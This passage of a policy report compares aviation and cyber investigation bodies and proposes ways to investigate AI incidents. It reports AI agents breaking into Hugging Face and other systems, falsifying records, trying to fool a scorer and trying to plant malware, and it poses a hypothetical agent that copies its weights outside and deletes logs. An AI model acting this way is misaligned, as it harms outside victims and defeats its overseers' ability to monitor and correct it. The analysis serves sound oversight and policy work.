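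Insurers' involvement could become a bigger problem if policies start to depend on the grades. If a policy excluded category 5 attacks, the insurer would save money whenever the centre chose a 5 over a 4, and the customer would lose its cover. A government could have a similar stake if it used grades to decide when to release emergency aid. Leiserson suggests this because the United States has never spent its cyber recovery fund, partly due to officials' difficulty in assessing what counts as a "significant incident". That would make the grades more useful, but would also give people more reason to lobby the graders.

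Like the incident databases' severity labels, the centre's scale measures past harm, so it would be a poor way to identify an AI warning shot. The Hugging Face attack probably cost far less than £100 million, so it might not have qualified for a grade. But Martin has also used the scale to grade a possible future attack. He told Computer Weekly that an attack by Volt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking group, would be a category 5. An AI declarer could grade both actual and possible harm, giving an incident a 0 for the damage it did and perhaps a 4 for the damage a more capable model could do. The second grade would be much less certain, so it would need its own statement of confidence.

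### The board that lost its members

The United States had a Cyber Safety Review Board, whose role went beyond grading to investigating major incidents and recommending changes. President Biden ordered its creation in 2021, after the SolarWinds attack. The Record reported that its 20 members came from government agencies and private companies.

Biden's order told the Cyber Safety Review Board to begin with the SolarWinds attack, but the board never reviewed it. The board instead studied a flaw in Log4j, a widely used piece of software, and officials later said that others had already examined SolarWinds closely. But nobody had produced the public account Biden had asked for, which might have embarrassed both Microsoft and the government. Whatever the reason, when officials choose a board's cases, it can avoid an awkward one without making a false finding.

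The board's best work was its 2024 report on Microsoft. Chinese hackers had broken into the company's email service in 2023 and taken tens of thousands of messages from American officials' accounts. The board found that Microsoft could have prevented the attack and that its "security culture was inadequate and requires an overhaul". It also found that Microsoft had relied on a customer to notice the break-in (Rosenzweig, *Quo iisti CSRB?*, 2026).

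The report also exposed an error in the explanation Microsoft published in September 2023 of how the hackers probably stole a crucial digital key. Microsoft had told the board by November that the explanation was inaccurate, but didn't correct it publicly until March 2024, after repeated questions from the board. An outside body with access could therefore get a company to correct a mistake that readers had no way of finding.

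Microsoft cooperated voluntarily, since the board couldn't compel anyone to give evidence. In *What's Next for the Cyber Safety Review Board?*, Greene (2025) worries that the next company might refuse. Greene led the team that drafted Biden's order and later joined the board, so he is not a neutral observer, but he is candid about its faults. He wants the board to have a limited power to demand evidence, and officials outside the board to approve each use. He thinks companies would cooperate more readily if they knew the power existed.

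Greene also says that members from technology companies had the necessary expertise but often had to recuse themselves because of connections to the companies under review. He proposes letting the board add temporary voting members for each case. An AI board would probably need a large pool of substitutes too.

He thinks the biggest mistake in the board's design may have been its closeness to CISA, the government's cyber defence agency. While CISA was helping telephone companies respond to Salt Typhoon, a Chinese spying campaign, the companies feared that CISA would share what they said with the board. Greene spent months assuring them that it wouldn't. AISI could have the same problem if it both helped developers test their models and judged their failures in public.

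The board was still investigating Salt Typhoon when the Trump administration dismissed all its members in January 2025, so the public never got its report. A memo cited a commitment to "eliminating the misuse of resources", according to SecurityWeek's *DHS Disbands Cyber Safety Review Board*. Axios' *Board firings, loyalty tests thin out U.S. government's cyber bench* (2025) reported that the administration dismissed the members of every advisory board at the Department of Homeland Security, including its AI Safety and Security Board, so it need not have been trying to protect anyone in the Salt Typhoon case.

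In May 2025, four Democratic senators asked the department to restore the board (Office of Senator Mark Warner, *Warner, Colleagues Call on DHS to Prioritize Cybersecurity*, 2025), but it had not returned by late November 2026. That month, Microsoft's email service failed for nearly a day, a fault grounded flights across the country, and systems at the bank JPMorgan Chase and the National Security Agency went down. Rosenzweig pointed out that the public had only the explanations of the organisations responsible. Microsoft blamed a configuration problem, and the transport secretary blamed a router. Some people suspected that the rush to adopt AI and to patch flaws AI had found caused the failures, but there was no independent board to confirm or rule this out.

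Britain's monitoring centre is safer from this kind of dismissal because ministers don't appoint its committee. Martin publicly criticised the government's £1.5 billion loan guarantee for JLR as "an unfortunate precedent", according to SC Magazine UK's *UK watchdog raises concerns over Jaguar Land Rover's cyber bailout*. But a private body can't demand records, and it would need them more to find out why an AI agent attacked someone than to estimate lost car sales.

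Some members of Congress want a public body to review AI incidents. In September, Senator Ed Markey proposed a federal board to investigate AI-driven cyber attacks and failures of oversight at companies such as OpenAI (Johnson, 2026, *New bill would create federal investigative body for AI-driven hacks*). In November, lawmakers from both parties proposed a joint cyber and AI review board (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board*). A new group of 26 House members also plans to bring together developers, independent experts and officials to brief lawmakers after AI incidents (Smalley, 2026, *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns*). These briefings could happen quickly, but they would not replace an investigation.

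A board created by Congress would be harder to abolish than one that depended on a president's order. It would also need fixed terms, limits on dismissal and a way to fill empty seats if a president refused to. Trump stopped the Cyber Safety Review Board's work without repealing Biden's order, by dismissing the board's members and not replacing them.

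## Why are air accident findings trusted?

Biden's officials modelled the Cyber Safety Review Board on the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates air crashes. Unlike the cyber board, the NTSB can demand evidence and has a long record. It has investigated about 153,000 aviation accidents and incidents in the United States, according to its *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (2026). People generally accept its account of a crash, even though the airline and the manufacturer usually help gather the evidence.

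### Rules that countries agreed in advance

Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the 1944 treaty on civil aviation, sets out how countries investigate crashes. ICAO, the UN's civil aviation agency, maintains the annex. An "accident" is an event, between the time people board the aircraft and the time they leave it, in which someone dies or is seriously injured, the aircraft suffers damage that would normally need major repair, or the aircraft goes missing. A "serious incident" is an event in which an accident was highly likely. ICAO notes that the difference between the two "lies only in the result".

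Countries must investigate serious incidents as well as accidents if the aircraft weighs more than 2,250 kg. They must therefore investigate a near miss between two airliners, just as they would a collision. By contrast, most AI reporting laws apply only after harm has occurred.

Investigators still have to judge how close an accident was. Hong Kong's Air Accident Investigation Authority (AAIA) considers the most credible way an incident could have got worse, then how effective the remaining defences were. The same method would work for some AI incidents. When Mythos 5 tried to plant malware in an open-source project during AISI's test, little more than a stranger's warning and the maintainer's refusal stopped it. But countries may not investigate even when they have a duty to. An Australian paper for ICAO reported a suspicion that countries investigate too few serious incidents, because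 so few of the reports ICAO holds are about such incidents.

The country where an aircraft crashes runs the investigation. If the crash is in international waters, the country of registration runs it. The countries where the airline is based and where the aircraft was designed and built can each send a representative, with advisers from the companies that designed and built it. The representatives can examine the wreckage, see all the relevant evidence and join discussions about the cause, but the investigator in charge controls the work. The United States can therefore take part whenever a Boeing crashes abroad, but it can't take over the investigation or keep other countries out.

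The investigating body must be independent of the aviation regulator and have unrestricted access to the evidence. It must send a preliminary report to the other countries involved within 30 days. ICAO's *What are the accident investigation provisions in Annex 13* explains that a country may keep this report confidential, though ICAO recommends publishing it if the accident has attracted a lot of public attention. The final report should be public within 12 months if possible. If it's late, the country must publish an update on each anniversary of the accident.

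IATA's *ICAO Annex 13 at a Glance* (2026) lists factual information, analysis, conclusions about causes, and safety recommendations as the parts of a final report. These are close to the three parts of a declaration, except that air investigators usually give the warning as a list of recommended changes.

Under Annex 13, the only purpose of an investigation is to prevent accidents, not to assign blame or liability. Countries must keep it separate from any court case, and they normally can't release cockpit recordings or witness statements for other uses. ICAO's reason is that people may stop talking openly to investigators if they expect their words to be used against them.

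### The NTSB's powers

Congress created the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) in 1967 as part of the Department of Transportation and made it independent in 1974, which made it easier for the board to criticise the department's agencies. The president nominates its five members and the Senate confirms them. Its investigators can enter a crash site, take wreckage, inspect company records, issue subpoenas and decide how to test damaged parts. The NTSB's investigation takes priority over other federal investigations unless the attorney general concludes that the crash was probably a crime.

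Airliners also carry two recorders that can survive a crash. One stores data such as speed, altitude and the position of the controls, and the other records sound in the cockpit. These recordings can still be lost. In January 2024 a panel blew off an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737 in flight. The voice recorder kept only two hours of sound, and nobody switched it off in time, so it recorded over the emergency. Boeing also couldn't produce a record of who had last removed the panel. But investigators had the aircraft and determined that four bolts were missing when Boeing delivered it, according to the NTSB's *Annual Report to Congress 2025*.

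The U.S. Code also bars anyone from using any part of an NTSB report in a civil lawsuit for damages. Mondaq's *Federal Court Strikes NTSB Report And Expert Opinion That Relied On It* describes a case in which a judge threw out both the report and parts of an expert's statement based on it. The ban covers the board's report on the probable cause, so the board can name a cause without deciding who pays. Litigants can use investigators' factual reports, which the eCFR distinguishes from the board's report, so companies still have some reason to be guarded about the facts.

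The NTSB's independence isn't completely secure. In May 2025 President Trump dismissed its vice-chair, Alvin Brown, although the law allows a president to remove members only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. Brown sued. The board kept working with its remaining members, but the Cyber Safety Review Board couldn't continue after Trump dismissed all of its members.

### A warning Congress was slow to act on

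The NTSB can't regulate anyone or enforce its advice. It has issued 15,682 safety recommendations, and other people decide what to do about them.

On 29 January 2025 an Army helicopter and an American Airlines regional jet collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing all 67 people on board. Within six weeks the NTSB had found 15,214 occasions in just over three years when an airliner and a helicopter near the airport came within about a mile of each other and were less than 400 feet apart in altitude. It called the design of the airspace an intolerable risk and issued urgent recommendations, which the transportation secretary acted on immediately. The board didn't determine the cause of the collision until ten months later. An investigative body can therefore sometimes issue a warning before it has determined the cause of an accident, if it has good evidence that the danger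 is continuing.

In January 2026 the NTSB mainly blamed the aviation regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The FAA had let helicopters fly close to the airport without safeguards to separate them from planes, and had failed to review data or act on earlier recommendations, according to Shepardson (2026), in *NTSB chair urges Congress to pass aviation safety legislation*.

The board made 50 recommendations. The most disputed would require aircraft in busy airspace to carry ADS-B In, a system that shows pilots where nearby aircraft are. In a simulation by the NTSB (2026), the jet's crew would have received alerts 59 and 35 seconds before the collision.

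The Senate had unanimously passed the ROTOR Act, which would require the system, in December 2025. In February, the House voted 264 to 133 in favor, one vote short of the two-thirds majority needed under a fast-track procedure. House committee leaders had a rival bill, the ALERT Act, but the NTSB told them on 26 February that it couldn't support the bill because key recommendations were missing. They revised the bill, and a month later the NTSB's *Statement from the National Transportation Safety Board* (2026) confirmed that the new version would address its recommendations once agencies had carried it out. The House passed the revised bill by 396 votes to 10 in April.

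The two chambers then spent months negotiating. The main obstacle was ADS-B In, according to Roll Call's *Army findings inject urgency into air safety bill talks* (2026), and the House also wanted wider exemptions for the military. The Army's own investigation, which became public in October, supported using ADS-B In in crowded airspace. Funk reported in November that negotiators had settled the rules for civilian aircraft but not for the military (*Congress agrees on civilian plane locator mandate*, 2026). The negotiators agreed on a final text on 7 December, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Deal Reached on Bipartisan ROTOR ACT* (2026), but Congress still had to pass it.

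The argument was mostly about equipment, cost and military secrecy, not about how the aircraft had collided. The NTSB's reputation probably helped get the House bill rewritten, since few politicians want to vote for a safety bill that the crash investigators have called inadequate. But the NTSB had asked for ADS-B In before the collision, and the FAA hadn't required it. Trusted investigators may still wait years for others to accept their advice, sometimes until after a disaster.

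The NTSB's lack of regulatory power may also make its findings more believable, because a regulator that investigates a crash may have to judge its own rules, as the FAA would have done in this case.

### Experts with something to lose

The NTSB investigates about 2,000 aviation events and 500 other accidents a year with about 400 employees, according to the NTSB's *The Party System*. It can't employ a specialist in every engine and cockpit display, so it invites manufacturers, airlines and unions to join investigations as "parties". The FAA is automatically a party, and the NTSB chooses the others.

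Parties' engineers help collect and check the facts. NTSB staff write the analysis, and the board members vote on the cause. The Code of Federal Regulations (2022) lets parties submit their own findings, but the board doesn't have to adopt them. Lawyers and insurers' representatives can't take part. Everyone who takes part must sign an NTSB form certifying that they are there to help the safety investigation, not to prepare for a lawsuit.

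The NTSB can also punish a party that breaks the rules. In June 2024 a Boeing executive gave reporters unpublished details about the panel that had blown off the Alaska Airlines jet. The NTSB cut off Boeing's access to information from the investigation, though the company remained a party.

In *Safety in the Skies* (2000), a study the NTSB commissioned, the research institute RAND warned that this system has a built-in conflict of interest, because the companies that know most about an aircraft are also the ones victims' families are most likely to sue. RAND thought the conflict was most dangerous after complex crashes, when the NTSB relies heavily on the manufacturer's knowledge and the manufacturer could lose a great deal of money. It also found that the agency's staff were overworked, which left them less able to check what the parties told them. RAND recommended making more use of experts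 from universities and government laboratories.

The investigation of USAir flight 427 supports part of RAND's concern. The Boeing 737 crashed near Pittsburgh in 1994, killing 132 people, after its rudder swung fully to one side. Boeing argued that a startled pilot had probably pressed the wrong pedal. In 1996, the pilots of an Eastwind Airlines 737 had similar trouble with the rudder but landed safely, so investigators had an intact aircraft to test and a crew to interview. In 1999 the NTSB concluded that a valve had most likely jammed and made the rudder move the opposite way from the pilot's command.

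The board blamed Boeing's design despite the company's involvement. But that finding took more than four years, and the board might have found it much harder to reject Boeing's explanation without the Eastwind near miss.

### When countries disagree

In October 1999 EgyptAir flight 990, a Boeing 767, dived into the Atlantic off Massachusetts, killing all 217 people on board. It crashed in international waters, so Egypt was responsible for the investigation, but it delegated the work to the NTSB. In 2002 the board concluded that the relief first officer's control inputs had caused the crash, but it didn't determine why he had made them. Egypt's civil aviation authority rejected that conclusion and argued that a mechanical fault in the elevators, which control the aircraft's pitch, was a likely cause.

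Both countries had an interest in the outcome, since Egypt owned the airline and Boeing is an American company, so their interests alone couldn't show which one to believe. But they had the same recordings, and the NTSB had tested the elevator failures that Egypt proposed. None matched the recorded flight, so the NTSB had the better case. Many Egyptians still didn't accept its finding, partly because American news reports had suggested suicide within weeks of the crash. Perhaps no finding by an American agency could have persuaded them after that.

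The dispute over Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 was narrower. The Boeing 737 MAX crashed in March 2019, killing 157 people, less than five months after another 737 MAX had crashed in Indonesia. Ethiopia ran the investigation and sent the flight recorders to France rather than the United States to be read. Its final report, in December 2022, attributed the crash to MCAS, flight-control software that had repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a false sensor reading.

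| Question | Ethiopia | United States | France |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did MCAS push the nose down? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Did the crew's handling of the flight contribute? | Not a cause | Yes | Yes, and the report gave it too little attention |
| Why did the sensor fail? | An electrical fault that dated from production | Probably a bird strike | Not the focus of its comments |

Again, Ethiopia owned the airline and the United States was defending the reputation of its largest aircraft maker. France's position is more informative because Airbus, Boeing's main rival, has its headquarters there. France had little reason to protect Boeing, but it still agreed with the Americans about the crew.

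Annex 13 requires the investigating country either to amend its draft in response to other countries' comments or, if those countries ask, to attach the comments (AIN, *Aviation Heeds Lessons from ICAO Annex 13*, 2023). The NTSB complained that Ethiopia hadn't attached the NTSB's latest comments, so the agency published them itself. France also published its own comments. ICAO couldn't force Ethiopia to comply, but readers could still compare all three accounts.

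None of this delayed the warning. Satellite tracking and a part from the wreckage suggested that the aircraft had crashed in the same way as the one in Indonesia, and regulators around the world grounded the 737 MAX within days without needing to know why the sensor had failed.

### Why pilots report near misses to NASA

When a crew nearly crash, they may be the only people who know, and they may have made a mistake for which they could lose their licences. In autumn 1974, a United Airlines crew approaching Washington's Dulles Airport misunderstood their clearance, descended too early and narrowly missed a mountain. United warned its own pilots, but six weeks later, on 1 December, a TWA crew made the same mistake and hit the mountain, killing all 92 people on board.

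The FAA set up a national reporting scheme the following year, but pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could punish them, so the FAA asked NASA, which had aviation experts but no power over pilots, to collect the reports. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System opened in 1976. Its staff read each report, remove anything that could identify the sender and alert the FAA and airlines to urgent hazards. The FAA normally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot sent NASA a report within ten days. Pilots can't use the scheme to hide crimes or accidents.

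The scheme has limits. People choose what to report, so the number of reports doesn't reliably measure how often something happens, and once NASA removes the names, nobody can ask the pilot more questions. Somebody also has to act on the information. The FAA had data on thousands of close encounters near Reagan National before the 2025 collision there.

A confidential reporting system for AI could help, for example, an engineer who ignored an alert and now regrets it. After OpenAI dismissed three researchers in a dispute over their contact with outsiders, its staff might prefer to report to an organisation that can't punish the company and won't reveal who reported. But anonymity would be harder to protect than in aviation. Thousands of pilots might have flown a particular approach, whereas perhaps six people were on call when an AI agent escaped, so their manager could easily guess who had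 reported it.

### What would work for AI

| | Air accident under Annex 13 | Hugging Face attack |
|---|---|---|
| Who controls the evidence? | The investigator in charge | OpenAI and Hugging Face |
| Who chooses the questions? | The investigating authority | OpenAI and the outside investigators, by agreement |
| What can the company do? | Supply experts and comment on the draft | Supply data and staff, comment on the draft and redact it |
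| Who gives the first account? | The investigating authority, within 30 days | The two companies |
| When is the full report due? | Within 12 months if possible | No deadline |

AI investigators would benefit most from taking custody of the evidence early. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI itself decided to lock away its main model, whereas an air investigator would expect to decide what happens to the wreckage. An AI investigator could require a company to preserve the model, its instructions and its transcripts from the day the company discovers an incident, and could supervise any tests on the company's machines.

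AI companies could also take part without controlling the result. Investigators need OpenAI's engineers as much as the NTSB needs Boeing's. But if OpenAI had been only a party to the investigation, it could have submitted objections for readers to judge, but not redacted the report.

Separating the investigation from regulation and blame would also help. Anthropic might have been quicker to call its models' behaviour misaligned if lawyers couldn't have used that conclusion in court. One drawback is that victims may want someone to blame, but they could still sue on the facts.

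### What wouldn't work

An airliner crash is obvious, but an AI incident can go unnoticed. Anthropic, for example, took seven months to find a break-in by one of its models. A deadline of 30 days after the event would be useless in such cases, so the deadline would have to run from discovery, which would give companies less reason to look hard for incidents.

Regulators also tell airlines what to record, for how long and in what kind of box. AI companies decide this for themselves, and their transcripts are in different formats. A common standard would be feasible, but a transcript would still be quite different from a flight recording of the rudder's movements, because the transcript includes the model's own explanation of its actions, which may be wrong.

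The hardest problem is that an AI agent may tamper with the evidence. People on an aircraft occasionally do this. Both recorders stopped before SilkAir flight 185 crashed in Indonesia in 1997, and American investigators suspected that a pilot had switched them off. But the aircraft itself never tampers with evidence, whereas some of the agents in the Hugging Face attack falsified records. Investigators of an AI incident would therefore need records that the agents can't reach, such as network logs on a separate system or the victim's data, and would have to check the agents' transcripts against them.

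## What arrangement could declare an AI warning shot?

An investigator can take custody of a company's records only if a law allows it. Members of Congress have proposed several laws on AI incidents since July 2026, but none appears to have passed by early December. Eleven AI bills cleared House committees over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

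### The proposals

In the Guardian in September, Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena, who had studied whether California's law covered the Hugging Face attack, called for a new federal agency. According to Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'*, they wrote that no existing agency had both the mandate and the expertise to investigate the attack, and that as far as they knew, everyone who had examined it did so with OpenAI's consent. Their proposed agency would resemble the NTSB and could compel documents and testimony, examine the AI systems involved and work with outside experts such as METR. To protect developers, it would open a case only after a clear trigger and investigate only that incident. The law would shield some confidential information, and a single agency would have priority so that a company didn't face several inquiries at once.

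Senator Ed Markey's bill comes closest to this in Congress. The president would appoint the board's five members, subject to Senate confirmation, for five-year terms, with no more than three from one party. Johnson reports that the board could subpoena witnesses, would employ engineers and malware analysts, and would not assign fault. It would also study near misses. But its reviews would cover attacks that affect federal systems or critical infrastructure, and Hugging Face probably counts as neither. The board might still have taken up the case under its duty to examine weaknesses in the AI supply chain, because so many developers download models from Hugging Face.

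The Stop Rogue AI Act would direct NIST, the federal standards agency, to write guidance on managing AI agents, but it wouldn't create an investigator. Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced the bill on 9 September, according to the Office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer's *Gottheimer Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Stop Rogue AI Agents* (2026). The guidance would explain how organisations can list every agent on their systems, verify who built it, monitor it and revoke its access. It would also cover tamper-proof logs, but NIST would have a year to write it and most organisations wouldn't have to follow it, according to Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (2026). Such logs would have helped after the Hugging Face attack, in which some agents falsified records.

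Two July bills also address evidence about AI incidents. The AI Kill Switch Act would make developers report incidents and preserve forensic records, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models* (2026). Senator Mark Warner's bill, the U.S. Senate's *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* (2026), is meant to improve how the government tracks AI incidents. He introduced it on 21 July, the day OpenAI admitted the attack. AIP's *Secure AI Development Act of 2026* (2026) lists no co-sponsors.

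METR's own plan depends on companies agreeing to it. In July it asked them to log incidents systematically and investigate the worst in depth, with independent researchers leading or reviewing the work. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* describes the access METR wanted. Investigators would run the models involved, interview staff and use classifiers to count how often similar behaviour occurred in training. They might also remove parts of the training data to see how the model's behaviour changed. METR expected this to take weeks or months, and suggested narrower early investigations to give the public the basic facts. OpenAI's agreement with the three outside investigators gave them much less access, since they never got to run the main model.

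The American plan closest to an industry-funded standards body is the U.S. House of Representatives' *The Great American AI Act* (2026), a draft from June. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have to hire a licensed "independent verification organization" that CAISI had certified, according to Cybersecurity Dive. The draft defines the verifier's job as auditing compliance and assessing how well a developer manages catastrophic risk, so the verifier wouldn't have to investigate a particular incident. Two of the draft's backers later introduced a bill containing the part on audits and transparency reports, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*.

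| Proposal | Power to get evidence | Likely funding | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arnold and Llerena's agency | Could compel documents and testimony | Congress | Newspaper proposal |
| Markey's board | Could subpoena witnesses | Congress | Introduced in September |
| Stop Rogue AI Act | None; sets standards for logs | NIST's budget | Introduced in September |
| METR's investigations | By agreement with companies | Donors or companies | Partly tried at OpenAI and Anthropic |
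| Licensed verifiers | Audits that developers must undergo | Developers | Draft, with part introduced as a bill |
| Gomez and colleagues' international criteria | None; sorts incidents that someone has reported | No body to fund yet | Research paper |

Newer plans provide less for investigation. In November two Democrats and a Republican outlined the SAFE AI Act, which would make developers publish and enforce safety frameworks and disclose how they conduct autonomous research. Johnson (2026), in *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation*, reports that House Democrats also promised investigations of AI companies from January. Lawmakers from both parties proposed a cyber and AI review board in November, which would be more useful here, though DiMolfetta notes that their bill also covers safeguards for the government's own agents.

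### Objections

Some people doubt that Congress needs to do anything new. At a House hearing on 2 December, Representative Eric Burlison asked where existing laws fall short and how effective a regulation could be if it took two or three years to write. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a nonprofit, attributed the attacks to human decisions about test environments, credentials and objectives. He thought the Federal Trade Commission could already act against deceptive business practices.

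The commission could find out whether a company misled its customers, but that wouldn't show whether AI agents are becoming more dangerous. The main federal hacking law requires intent, and Johnson points out that in many of these cases nobody had asked the agent to break in. Burlison's worry about speed is a good argument against detailed technical rules, but a weaker one against an investigating body, whose power to demand records wouldn't need rewriting for each new model.

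A new agency would struggle to hire, because AI companies want the same people and can pay them more. Arnold and Llerena propose borrowing experts from outside. This would work for a few cases a year, but the agency's permanent staff would need to know enough to challenge the experts it borrowed.

Companies will also object that investigators could leak trade secrets or attack methods. METR's request to search training data sounds especially intrusive, but investigators could run their classifiers on the company's machines and take away only the counts. If the agency had to keep some evidence secret, a second team could read it and publish whether it agrees with the agency's conclusion.

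Punishment could make companies slower to disclose. On 1 October, Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy introduced a bill to make developers and operators criminally and civilly liable when their agents hack someone (Graham, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, 2026). Hawley's support for new AI rules puts him at odds with much of his party and the White House (Roll Call, *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents*, 2026), so the bill may not pass.

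Suppose a break-in would cost its developer $50 million in damages, and outsiders have a 30% chance of discovering one that the developer hides. Reporting it costs $50 million and hiding it costs $15 million on average, so a company that cares only about money hides it. Now suppose the law halves the damages for prompt reporting and adds a $60 million fine for concealment. Reporting then costs $25 million and hiding costs an average of $33 million (30% of $110 million), so the company reports. Without the discount, the fine would have to exceed about $117 million for the company to report, and California's maximum is $1 million.

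Disclosure is already slow, even without the new liability. In June, OpenAI's agents breached a statistics portal used by Australia's social services agency, and OpenAI learned of the breach in August. Australia's prime minister said the company did not tell his government until 10 September, in a message to a general inbox, according to Johnson.

Industry could capture an investigator through money, as it might if developers chose and paid their own verifiers. Advocates of a slowdown, who could use alarming findings to support their case, might also capture it by influencing appointments. In September, according to IAPP, Senator Bernie Sanders was planning a bill to ban the development of superintelligence and pause AI development. Markey's limit of three members per party wouldn't help much, because five people from two parties could all hold the same view of AI risk. Appointing members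 who disagree about that risk and publishing every dissent would be better.

National rivalry is harder to overcome. Axios reported that in early September American officials urged other G20 countries to take a hands-off approach to AI regulation. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) considers how countries that had agreed to limit AI might decide when to relax the limits, which is close to the reverse of declaring a warning shot. One option is a council of experts, but governments may weigh the risks differently from the council and see its verdict as a threat to their sovereignty. Finke suggests governments could give the council narrower questions instead. The United States and China might accept a joint finding that an agent had copied itself to an outside server long before they accepted one that AI development was too dangerous.

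### One body, several bodies or automatic triggers

One authoritative body can decide quickly, and everyone knows whom to blame if it is wrong. But a president who dislikes its findings needs to weaken only that body. Requiring several bodies to agree protects against such interference and against honest mistakes.

Suppose three bodies are each as reliable as the careful inspectorate described earlier, declaring a warning shot in 80% of real cases and 5% of false ones. Suppose also that 10% of suspected cases are real. If the bodies' mistakes are unrelated, the reliability of their joint declaration depends heavily on the rule for combining their verdicts.

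| Who must declare | Real cases declared | False cases declared | Chance that a declared case is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One body, acting alone | 80% | 5% | 64% |
| Any one of three | 99% | 14% | 44% |
| Two of three | 90% | 0.7% | 93% |
| All three | 51% | 0.01% | 99.8% |

Requiring two of three bodies to agree produces fewer false alarms and fewer missed cases than relying on one body, while requiring all three to agree misses almost half the real cases. The gain from the two-of-three rule would be smaller in practice if all three bodies read the same transcripts or used the same AI model to summarise them. Three bodies would also need three times as many experts as one, and the public would have to wait for the second-fastest body to decide.

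With automatic triggers, governments agree in advance that certain events will set off a notice, a duty to preserve evidence or a halt to testing, so nobody has to judge an event when it happens. EU financial rules work partly like this. Gomez and colleagues list the rules' thresholds for serious computer failures, which include effects on more than 10% of users or 100,000 clients, more than 24 hours of disruption and losses above €100,000.

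Simple triggers like these are easy to verify but may not match the danger. Finke describes the same trade-off for conditions in treaties, and warns that companies with money at stake will try to meet a condition whatever its purpose. A developer could avoid a trigger for unauthorised internet access by authorising internet access in every test. AISI deliberately gave the agents internet access in the test that went wrong in July, so that trigger would have missed the incident, although a trigger for attacks on outsiders would have caught it. An agent's clumsy accident could also set off the same trigger as an early sign of catastrophe.

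### Declarations with three grades

A declaration should state separately how sure the declarer is of the factual finding, the causal finding and the warning judgement. Gomez and colleagues already attach confidence levels to whether AI helped cause an incident. A declarer could do the same for all three parts, and publish a new dated version of the declaration whenever one of them changes.

The invented coding agent that copied some of its own weights to an outside server and then deleted the log entries shows how the grades fit together. Suppose a board is 95% sure that this happened. It thinks there is a 60% chance that the agent deleted the logs to hide the copying, and a 40% chance that it was only following an instruction to free up disk space. If the agent was hiding something, the board puts the chance that a stronger version would do grave harm at 40%. If it wasn't, the board puts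 that chance at 5%. The chance that the event is a real warning of grave harm is then:

0.95 × (0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.05) ≈ 25%

Investigators then rerun the job without the instruction about disk space, and the agent still deletes the logs almost every time. The board becomes 95% sure that the agent was hiding the copying, and the overall figure rises to about 36%. A government that had decided to act at 30% would now act. If the agent had stopped deleting the logs and the board had lowered its estimate of the chance of hiding to 10%, the overall figure would have fallen to about 8%.

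If the board had published only the first 25%, readers couldn't have known that most of the doubt it could quickly resolve was about the agent's motive, or which experiment would resolve that doubt. The 40% is the least certain number because it is a judgement about a model that doesn't exist yet, so the board should mark it as low confidence and explain what would change it.

### Replaying July and August 2026

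The dates of real events in this replay come from the record. What the three designs would have done is inference, and it assumes that the bodies already existed, had enough staff and used their powers promptly. Day zero is 20 July, when OpenAI learned that its own agents had attacked Hugging Face. Two days later is 22 July, two weeks is 3 August and two months is 20 September.

| | What happened | One body with legal powers (inferred) | Two of three bodies (inferred) | Automatic triggers (inferred) |
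|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who would have been told? | The FBI, by Hugging Face, before anyone knew whose agents they were | The agency, by Hugging Face by 16 July and by OpenAI around 20 July | All three bodies, at the same times | A government office, possibly in late May |
| Who would have secured the evidence? | Each company kept its own | The agency, by legal order | Each company, unless one of the bodies had legal powers | OpenAI, under a duty to preserve it |
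| After two days | OpenAI's preliminary account | The facts, with the cause marked as unknown | Probably nothing jointly | That a listed event had occurred |
| After two weeks | Hugging Face's timeline and seven bullet points from OpenAI | A likely motive, with low confidence | The basic facts | Nothing more |
| After two months | Two detailed reports, and warnings from OpenAI and from Cotra personally | A causal finding and a graded warning | The facts and main causes, and perhaps a majority warning | Nothing more |

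On 22 July a single agency could have declared it almost certain that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, because the two companies' records matched. It should have declined to say why they had done it, because even OpenAI called its findings preliminary, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), and experts disagreed about the behaviour. The computer scientist Alan Woodward told Scientific American that the agent hadn't really been "running amok". An official statement that the motive was unknown might have stopped OpenAI's mistaken account of the motive from spreading.

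By 3 August the agency might have found that the agents were mainly trying to fool the scorer. The outside investigators needed only six days on site to find this, and an agency with a legal order could have started before they did. It could also have asked for everything at once, including records of the week when agents broke into OpenAI's own systems. The agency would still have been wise to express low confidence, since an AI model would have had to do most of the reading.

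Two months might have been just enough time for the agency to reach a causal finding. Anthropic took about seven weeks to investigate its own break-ins experimentally, and AISI took nearly three months. The agency would have needed to run OpenAI's unreleased model under tight security. By 20 September it could also have compared the attack with the incidents at Anthropic, Meta and AISI. That comparison would have supported a warning that agents from several developers attack outsiders when a task seems to require it. The agency would have been much less sure about Cotra's fear of a lasting hidden operation inside an AI company.

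Three bodies would probably have given a more convincing warning in September, especially if one had been foreign and another had included sceptics. But they would have been slower in July, when people most needed the facts. A British institute also couldn't have forced OpenAI to share its transcripts, so the arrangement would have depended on OpenAI's goodwill or on an American body with legal powers.

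Only automatic triggers might have prevented the attack. An OpenAI team noticed agents reaching the internet without permission in late May, about six weeks before the break-in. A rule requiring an immediate report and a halt to the test could have brought in outsiders then, or after the monitoring alert of 27 June. But the staff on call in June decided that the test could continue, and they might also have decided that the rule didn't apply. It would have been more reliable for OpenAI's monitoring system to send the alert straight to a government office. Even that wouldn't have caught the Australian breach in June, because OpenAI didn't notice it until August.

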